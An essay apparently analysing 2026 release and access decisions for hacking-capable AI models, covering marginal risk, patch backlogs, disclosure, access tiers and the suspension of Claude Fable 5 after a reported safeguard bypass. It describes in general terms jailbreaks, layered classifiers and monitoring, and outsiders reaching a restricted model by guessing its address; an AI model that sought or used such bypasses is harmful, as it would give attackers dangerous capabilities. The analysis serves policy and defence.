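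In *System Over Model*, Fort then tried to answer the haystack objection. Aisle built a simple program that sends every file in a project to a cheap model and has a model review each finding several times. When Aisle ran it on the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, the most reliable open-weight model found the flaw in all three runs and raised no false alarm about it in the repaired version.

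Aisle next scanned the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, without telling the model where to look. Hundreds of possible flaws remained after the automatic review. Aisle examined the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of other AI tools and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one, and FreeBSD's security team was still assessing the severity of another, which had apparently been in the code for 26 years. The model fees for all this work, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws, came to less than $100.

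This answers much of the objection. Cheap models can search a large body of code if someone competent sorts through what they flag. But Fort expects that the method would miss many of the flaws Aisle had found with its more sophisticated system. Because the sorting takes skill, the added danger also depends on who the attacker is. A criminal group with skilled staff could have copied Aisle's method in April, so Mythos would have added less for them than for an amateur.

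Aisle did not show that small models could build the exploits. To take over a FreeBSD machine, Mythos had to deliver more than 1,000 bytes of instructions through a flaw that let in about 300 at a time, so it split them across 15 requests. When Aisle described the problem to the small models, none found that solution, though several suggested others that Aisle did not test. Fort agrees that Mythos is better than the small models at this sort of creative engineering, but argues that defenders seldom need it. Attackers do need it, so his argument is stronger evidence that defenders can do without Mythos than that attackers can.

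Aisle's results also reduce the benefit of a release, which people who cite them against the restriction tend to overlook. If cheap models can find most of the flaws, defenders lose less when a developer withholds its best model. In the earlier example, Reed put the loss from keeping the model from the public at $60 million a month. Suppose half of that loss came from finding fewer flaws, and defenders could do 90 percent of the flaw-finding with cheap models. The loss would then be $33 million a month. A restricted release that preserves 60 percent of the benefit would cost about $13 million a month, which is less than the $20 million of harm Reed expects from a general release, so Reed would switch to restricting the model.

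### A jump in exploits and an unclear gain in finding flaws

Epoch AI also distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them when it reviewed the public evidence in June 2026. To measure exploitation, it combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen tests of an early version of Mythos and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on many benchmarks.

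No benchmark for finding flaws was hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. The rise suggests that Mythos is better at finding flaws than earlier models, but Glasswing's free credits probably also contributed by paying for much more searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

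The software library curl is a cleaner comparison, because its maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is among the most heavily checked code in the world, so this result shows how little Mythos adds when others have already checked the code thoroughly, but it is weak evidence about neglected software, such as a hospital's. Epoch suspects that the practical gain in finding flaws comes mainly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, which save people time.

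Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, answering a charge that he had been too alarmist about Mythos, said he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*). Epoch's results suggest that the answer depends on the ability. Someone worried about amateurs with working exploits has good grounds for a high m, but m should be lower for skilled attackers looking for flaws.

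### How long the lead lasted

A model that is seven months ahead of the trend may have a smaller lead over some rivals. GPT-5.5 came out the same month Mythos was announced. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, a simulated network, as often as the first version of Mythos had. A newer version of Mythos did better, and also completed a second simulated network that no earlier model had completed.

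Open-weight models took longer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

| Model | Date | Average steps out of 32 | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
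| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | June 2026 | 11 | not stated |
| Kimi K3 (open weights planned for late July) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was further behind at building exploits. It was tested on 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and none of its exploits could run arbitrary code, the most serious result an exploit can achieve. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

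In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Any estimate of marginal risk should include price, because an attacker with a cheap model can afford to try many more targets.

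By December an open-weight model had caught up on at least one measure. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's next model matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 succeeded Mythos Preview in June, and Epoch judged it modestly better at hacking. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so David Lindner's forecast that China would have an equivalent in five or six months was close. K3.1 Pro may not match Mythos at building exploits, where Mythos's advance was greatest.

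How long the lead lasted therefore depends on which rival model is used for comparison. GPT-5.5 was nearly as good within weeks, but testers switched off the public version's safeguards to measure its full ability, so a criminal with an ordinary account could not count on the same results. An open-weight model at this level took about seven months to appear. Criminals can run their own copies of such a model, which nobody can monitor or withdraw.

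AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. The earlier example gives a rough idea of what that time is worth. Holt expected a restricted release to save $76 million a month, or $532 million over seven months if attackers gained no help from elsewhere. If m instead falls steadily to zero over those seven months, the monthly saving falls too, reaching zero after a little more than five months. The total saving is then about $200 million, plus the value of any lasting repairs.

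### When the baseline moves

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises the risk by 5 percent compared with the level just before. The total increase is

**1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent.**

None of the ten increases looks large, and a rule against releasing any model that raises risk by more than 10 percent would have allowed all ten releases.

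Something like this has happened with hacking. According to AISI, the best models two years before Mythos could barely complete beginner-level tasks. It took a long series of releases to get from there to a model that could take over a full network, and anyone defending one of those releases could often have pointed to a rival's model that was nearly as good. A similar claim, that the disputed output was available elsewhere, came up over Claude Fable 5 in June.

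The problem is worse when two developers finish equivalent models at the same time. Suppose either model would add $100 million of harm a month, and a second would add nothing because attackers need only one. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds nothing if the other goes ahead. If both release their models for this reason, the result is $100 million of harm a month, and neither release counts as the cause.

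One objection to judging each release by the risk it adds is that small increases compound. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5 percent raise it by about 63 percent in total. There are two good replies. A developer that withholds the tenth model prevents only the tenth increase, so the marginal comparison is still the right one for a single developer's decision. The 63 percent also leaves out improvements in defence. If each release also helps defenders cut the risk by 5 percent, the risk after ten releases is about 98 percent of what it was at the start. The objection therefore has force only if attackers gain more from each release than defenders do.

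One remedy is to measure the total increase in risk since a fixed date, as well as the increase from the latest release. If a regulator allowed risk to rise 25 percent above its level on that date, the first four releases in the example would pass and the fifth would not. But the fifth developer would then have to hold back mostly because of what the other four did, and its restraint would prevent only a small part of the harm. A single company has little reason to accept such a limit on its own, so the limit makes more sense as a rule for the whole industry.

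The choice of baseline can also change how dangerous a single release looks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before publishing the weights. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent, so K3.1 Pro scores 9.5 points lower than the model Moonshot could have published and 48 points higher than the one it replaced. It adds little to the ability to attack networks that Claude Mythos 5 already has, but it puts that ability beyond any developer's control. Moonshot and a critic can therefore fairly disagree about whether Moonshot reduced the danger or raised it a great deal.

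### Clauses about rivals' releases

Some developers have written the marginal argument into their rules. When OpenAI updated its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it said it might "adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

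Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the clause probably remains in force, though the company may have changed its wording.

One argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards prevent little harm when a rival sells an equally capable model that is easier to misuse. Suppose the rival's safeguards let through 80 percent of misuse, while OpenAI's let through 10 percent. Attackers will use the rival's model. OpenAI's filters will still turn away some legitimate users, such as security researchers, and many of them may move to the rival. Relaxing the filters somewhat would serve those users and add little risk. A company that states its conditions in advance is also easier to hold to account than one that promises never to change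 and then quietly does.

But in the same example, OpenAI could let through 70 percent of misuse and still be more protective than its rival. A third developer with a similar clause could then point to OpenAI and let through 75 percent. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but a developer that measures each change against the latest baseline could find every step too small to matter, as in the example of the ten releases. OpenAI also makes all of these judgements itself. Outsiders can object when it announces a change publicly, but they can't stop it.

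The clause would be easier to defend if it let a rival's release justify relaxing safeguards only for the abilities the rival's model has. K3.1 Pro arguably meets OpenAI's description of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its publication weakens the case for strict hacking filters on a model about as good as Claude Mythos 5, but does not justify loosening them on a much stronger one.

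A developer of closed models can also tighten its safeguards again if it has misjudged the baseline, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot, because nobody can take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends a wider margin of safety for open weights, with tests that trigger extra precautions at lower levels of capability. The framework, written jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.2, also gives full weight to the benefits of openness. Under OpenAI's clause, a rival's release can be a reason to ask for less protection, whereas the framework asks for more protection from developers that publish weights, whose releases also raise the baseline permanently for everyone else.

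## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from access

A release that greatly helps attackers may still do more good than harm if it helps defenders even more. In the earlier formula, the attackers' gain is counted as added harm, A × m × s, and the defenders' gain as part of D, the benefit lost by holding back. For a hacking model, the balance depends heavily on how fast people repair software, because both sides can use the model to find the same flaws but defenders also have to fix them.

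### The life of a software flaw

Usually, someone discovers a flaw and reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write and release a fix, and then users install it.

A capable model helps attackers and defenders about equally in finding flaws. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while defenders have to find every flaw an attacker might. But defenders can search the code before they release it, when no users are exposed. Companies that keep their source code secret have a further advantage, but it is shrinking. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that can look for weaknesses in a finished program without its source code.

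An attacker who finds a flaw can use it immediately, but a well-meaning finder has to report it privately and, by convention, give the maintainers 90 days before publishing details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. A model can draft the report, but it also makes bad reports easy to send. The maintainers of the software library curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

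A model helps defenders most when they repair vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported in June that many Glasswing partners use Mythos to write patches. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) points out that AI-written patches can introduce new security problems, so someone still has to check them.

Once the fix is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what the flaw was, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. This used to take skill and time, but Mythos's clearest advance was in building exploits, which is the hard part. A model can also give defenders some help by writing temporary filters that block likely attacks while users install the fix.

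Installing patches depends mostly on people. A model can help test a patch, but a hospital still has to decide when to take its systems down. Before Mythos, organisations took a median of 38 days to fix flaws under active attack, and a better model does little to shorten that delay. But it can help attackers build exploits faster, which makes slow installation more dangerous.

### The speed and cost of repair

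In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Defenders had some advantages, since the developers could write one fix for everyone and the publicity gave site owners a strong reason to install it. A flaw in an obscure library would not get as much attention or be patched as quickly.

Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compared the episode to Dan Kaminsky's 2008 discovery of a flaw in the internet's address system, which many companies had to fix together in secret. Moussouris thinks AI added little to the familiar problem of coordinating so many parties, but expects many more such cases as people use AI tools to audit the same foundational code.

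Updating in a hurry is also risky. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. The update changed how CrowdStrike's software detected attacks rather than repairing a flaw, but it reached customers almost at once, as an urgent patch would.

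The episode shows why a careful operator may wait before installing a fix, even though waiting leaves the system open to attack. A fix installed in a hurry may itself bring the system down.

### How unrepaired flaws pile up

Suppose a group of maintainers can repair 10 flaws a month and people used to report 8. The maintainers kept up. Then a capable model raises the number of reports to 40:

**Unrepaired flaws after t months = (40 − 10) × t**

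After a year, 360 flaws are waiting. If the maintainers work through them in order, a new flaw will wait three years. If they double their capacity to 20 a month, 240 flaws are waiting after a year, and a new one will wait one year.

The flaws existed before anyone reported them, so a longer queue adds danger only by giving attackers more time to find them before maintainers fix them. If attackers have a 1 percent chance each month of finding any given flaw, their chance of finding it during a three-year wait is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30 percent. If a general release triples the monthly chance to 3 percent, the three-year chance rises to about 67 percent. But if maintainers have also doubled their capacity, and this cuts the wait to one year, the chance is about 31 percent, so the faster repairs offset nearly all of the attackers' gain.

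Maintainers can also fix the serious flaws first instead of working through reports in order. If only 4 of the 40 monthly reports are serious, the rest can wait. This requires reliable severity ratings, and Claude's seem to run too high to be much help in deciding what to fix first. Among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5 percent in the top two grades of severity, while the maintainers put 51.3 percent there (Garrity 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

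### What Glasswing achieved

In Glasswing's first month, about 50 partners found more than ten thousand flaws in the top two grades of severity in their own software, Anthropic reported in May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. By October, Anthropic put the partners' total between April and July at 129,000 or more verified flaws, according to The Hacker News. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey.

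Those figures count the flaws found. Outsiders cannot tell how many of them the partners have repaired, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without announcing it (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). They can follow flaws from report to repair only in the part of the project where Anthropic scans open-source software. Coopersmith (2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*) recorded the tally for that work on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the tally for 2 November.

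| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Still unpatched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Over those 23 weeks, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, because Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. That backlog excluded many possible flaws that nobody had checked. Claude models had flagged 37,966 candidates by November, and outside security firms had reviewed about a sixth of them.

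The 99 percent reported as unpatched at the launch isn't directly comparable with the 88 percent in November, because it covered every vulnerability Mythos had found by then, including those maintainers hadn't heard about.

The backlog is probably smaller than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and some will be false alarms. It also misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in Anthropic's public ledger. Even if all of these were in the backlog, removing them would leave about 2,400 flaws, or two years' work.

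In May, Anthropic also said that few flaws had been repaired because most of the 90-day periods had not yet run out. By November, that could no longer explain the low number of repairs among the early reports. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of those flaws would have remained unpatched more than five months later. Anthropic's other explanation in May, that it was adding to an already overloaded system, has held up better. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

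Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* expressed suspicion about the May figures, partly because almost nothing had been patched and Anthropic withheld the details. VulnCheck's later criticism is more specific, but its count of 217 fixes comes from the ledger, whereas Anthropic's own total is 629. Garrity, who also wrote VulnCheck's November analysis, had noticed a similar gap in September. Anthropic keeps most details of a flaw out of the ledger until the disclosure period ends, which may account for part of the gap. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells vulnerability data, but Anthropic could settle the matter by reconciling its own numbers.

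VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and called the findings underwhelming. The low number could mean that the flaws were never much use to attackers, or that defenders fixed them in time, which was the project's purpose. Telling the two apart would require knowing how often attackers use similar flaws that nobody found early.

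### When disclosure helps defenders

Security researchers have argued for decades about publishing flaws, and many concluded that openness helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when that conclusion applies to other kinds of dangerous knowledge. In their framework, disclosure is more likely to reduce harm under these conditions:

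- Attackers would probably have discovered the knowledge themselves, or would struggle to use it.
- Defenders would not have had it otherwise.
- Disclosure brings more people to work on a solution.
- An effective solution exists.
- The solution is cheap to spread to everyone who needs it.

The factors on this list favor publishing ordinary software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw even if no one publishes it. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore see a reasonable case for publishing software flaws, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

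Publishing a flaw gives defenders one thing to fix, but releasing a hacking model lets attackers look for thousands of flaws that they have no reason to report to the maintainers. The backlog in open-source software also weakens the assumption that patches take only weeks. So the tradition of disclosure supports a head start for defenders followed by wider access better than it supports an immediate general release.

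Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the popular argument that researchers should publish because somebody else soon will. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make. If the two developers in the earlier example did this, neither would cite the other's release as a reason to go ahead.

### Why biology is different

Knowledge about making a dangerous virus does not meet the same conditions as knowledge about software flaws. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine after decades of work. Even a good vaccine has to be given to people one at a time. Shevlane and Dafoe allow that publication may make sense where scientists can develop an effective treatment reasonably quickly, but nobody can count on that for a new pathogen.

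An invented example shows how much repair matters. Suppose a release reveals 100 weaknesses, and each causes $100,000 of harm a month while it stays open. The harm in the first month is $10 million. If defenders close 30 percent of the remaining weaknesses each month, the harm falls to $7 million in the second month and $4.9 million in the third, and eventually totals about $33 million. If they can't close any, the harm stays at $10 million a month, and the total passes $33 million in the fourth month.

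An expert can want hacking tools shared as widely as possible and still want a model's knowledge of pathogens restricted, because defenders can use hacking tools to find and fix the weaknesses they exploit, but mostly can't do the same with knowledge of pathogens. Access to that knowledge also has benefits, such as medical research, but Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately consider only security.

Computer security also includes both repairable and unrepairable weaknesses. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who in 2003 published a way to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand. A hospital pump whose manufacturer no longer issues updates is also hard to repair, unlike a web browser. Criminals have also committed fraud by using a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive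 on the phone, and no software update can change people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Someone who favours wide access because software is easy to repair should be more cautious about AI abilities that exploit weaknesses like these.

### A head start for the few

The case for starting with large vendors is that one repair by Apple or Microsoft protects a vast number of people. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the first 50 or so, and estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. This partly answered Bruce Schneier and David Lie, who had written that fifty companies could not replace the expertise of the entire research community. Anthropic accepted that 200 would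 not be enough either, and expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools.

The complaint is strongest on behalf of organisations that run software they wrote themselves. If a regional bank has written its own payment system, Microsoft's patches won't fix it, and the bank benefits from Microsoft's head start only through safer products around that system. Such organisations can also fix the flaws they find. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a scanning tool that then ran on a weaker, generally available model. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

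Those 2,100 repairs also weaken the complaint a little, because the businesses made them without Mythos. Much of the early benefit was available to anyone willing to use a public model.

Independent researchers are a harder case. They mostly find flaws in other people's code, so giving them a better model adds to the backlog of repairs unless they also send working patches. But they also know about systems that large vendors ignore. Paying for repairs would help more than denying these researchers access, and Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. In August it set up a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). However, the credits pay for computing, and volunteers are mainly short of time.

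In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider scheme with three levels of access, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Anthropic says independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply as individuals for the lowest level, Defense Access. On a test of 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked 46 for users with Defense Access, according to The Hacker News. They blocked none at the next level, Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. A lone researcher who needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious may therefore still be unable to get one from the model.

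### OpenAI's wider circle

OpenAI began with a broader group than Glasswing's. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and, a week after the Mythos announcement, said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Glasswing chose members for the importance of their software, while OpenAI wanted to check people's identities against objective criteria and automate more of this over time. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

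OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels worked in May. When a user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit for a test system but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group for authorised break-in tests, would also run it against a live website. OpenAI meant GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable.

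This arrangement gives small firms and independent researchers most of what Glasswing denied them. GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos on the UK government's simulated network attack, so OpenAI was not offering a much weaker model. But an identity check doesn't establish what someone intends to do, so a criminal with a clean record and a plausible job could pass. OpenAI therefore still blocks some activities for users with ordinary trusted access, including stealing passwords and deploying malware.

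OpenAI has been more cautious with its strongest hacking model. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company at first limited GPT-6 Cyber, launched in November, to a small number of approved customers. The model had developed 948 exploits on Linux and identified 81 severe flaws in Firefox, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (Radar Digital, 2026). So by the end of the year the two companies' practices looked much more alike than they had in April, with both giving a fairly wide circle of vetted defenders some extra freedom and reserving the least restricted access for a small group.

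### Whether a restriction holds

Defenders gain less from a head start if attackers also get access. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. They apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors seems to have helped. The group used Mythos regularly for two weeks and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems.

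The group reportedly acted out of curiosity. But if hobbyists could get in on the first day, a competent intelligence service probably could too, so the restriction is more likely to have kept out ordinary criminals than states. States also had less to gain from access because they already had skilled hackers.

If each partner organisation has a 1 percent chance of letting an outsider in during the hold, the chance of at least one leak is about 40 percent with 50 organisations and 87 percent with 200. With thousands of vetted individuals, as in OpenAI's programme, a leak is close to certain. A wide programme therefore has to limit what a stolen account can do. From June, OpenAI required individual members who use its most capable and permissive hacking models to turn on stronger protection against account theft. Ordinary trusted access still blocks some uses, which would also hamper a thief.

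A developer can shut out intruders like these once it notices them, but not someone who steals the model's weights and runs them on their own machines.

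## How well safeguards must work before release

In a general release the developer does not vet users, so it relies on safeguards that limit what the model will do for attackers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 this way on 9 June 2026. Three days later, after outside researchers reported a narrow way around the safeguards, the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic shut the model down for everyone.

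Anthropic and the government agreed that the underlying model would be dangerous without safeguards. They disagreed about how well the safeguards had to work.

### Locking part of a public model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on the same day. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the layers of protection on Fable 5, the public version. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check each conversation as it happens and block requests or answers that look harmful. Anthropic also analyses past use for patterns of misuse.

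When a classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. According to CMOtech UK, the topics that trigger this are offensive hacking, some biology and chemistry, and large-scale attempts to copy the model's behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests. Rerouting therefore protects against tasks that only the stronger model can do, but the user may get much the same help from Opus 4.8 with a task it can also do.

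Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks and shut down attacks. This is a drawback for businesses with confidential material, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned them that data kept for safety monitoring might also become visible to the government.

Several imperfect layers can add up to strong protection. Suppose training stops 80 percent of harmful requests, the classifiers stop 95 percent of the rest, and monitoring catches half of what remains before it does damage. The share of misuse that gets through, s in the earlier formula, is then

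**0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005, or half a percent.**

This assumes that the layers fail independently. If one trick defeats both the training and the classifiers, only monitoring is left, and half of the misuse that relies on the trick gets through.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to give help that its safeguards should block. How much it matters depends on what help the model then gives.

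Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. For Fable 5 it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but the request falls within the margin and is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them and lets an attacker use the public model for hacking almost as if it had no classifiers.

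Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually, and suspected that no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak.

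A clean test record is limited evidence that safeguards will hold after release. In a bug bounty that formed one part of the testing, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But even if such testers would find one every 333 hours on average, they would have about a 5 percent chance of finding none in 1,000 hours, so the result can't rule out that rate. A hundred attackers working ten hours a week would put in 1,000 hours every week. Several thousand hours of testing give a tighter limit on the rate, but the public will always spend more time on a popular model than testers can. This is why Anthropic also relies on monitoring after release.

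### Three days in June, and the return

The researchers who reported the bypass worked at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. At least five other companies contacted senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

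On Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It now needed government approval before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

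Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July with a new classifier aimed at the reported bypass. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

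The two sides give different accounts of that Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. with a deadline and no details of the threat. They also disagree about what came before the launch. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the government had explicitly approved the release, but a source close to the company had said only that officials were told of it and did not object. Not objecting is weaker than approving and would leave officials freer to change their minds.

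### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he argued that only the guardrails separated the consumer model from the hacking abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic had wanted regulated as a cyberweapon. He considered a bypass that let people operate such a weapon serious. Sacks said that Dario Amodei had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted reluctantly. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company never refused to resolve the issue.

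Officials also responded to the complaint that they had singled out one company. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration. On this view, it hardly matters that weaker models could produce the same output as the jailbroken Fable 5. Officials see the output as a sign that the safeguards are faulty, and they worry about what else Fable 5 could do when those safeguards fail.

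A narrow bypass is a reasonable cause for concern, but it is weak evidence that safeguards are faulty, because strong safeguards have narrow bypasses too. Suppose officials initially saw a 5 percent chance that Fable 5's safeguards were weak, meaning that a universal jailbreak would be easy to find. Suppose also that a narrow bypass would turn up in the first three days 90 percent of the time if the safeguards were weak and 45 percent of the time if they were strong. Learning of such a bypass should then raise the officials' estimate from 5 percent to about 10 percent, or to about 18 percent if they had started at 10 percent.

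The best outside defence of the government explains why even a modest suspicion could be enough to justify the suspension. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export attorney calls the government's case persuasive and argues that if officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the conservative move was to stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. Access can be restored in a day, but nobody can recall an exploit once an attacker has it.

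Whether it makes sense to suspend a model first depends on what the suspension costs. If it costs users $3 million a day and a universal jailbreak would cause $20 million of harm a day, suspending the model is worthwhile if the chance of such a jailbreak is above 15 percent. The officials who began with a 10 percent suspicion should suspend it, and those who began with 5 percent should not. But the argument weakens each day that investigators look and find nothing worse, so it supports a suspension of a few days much better than one of almost three weeks.

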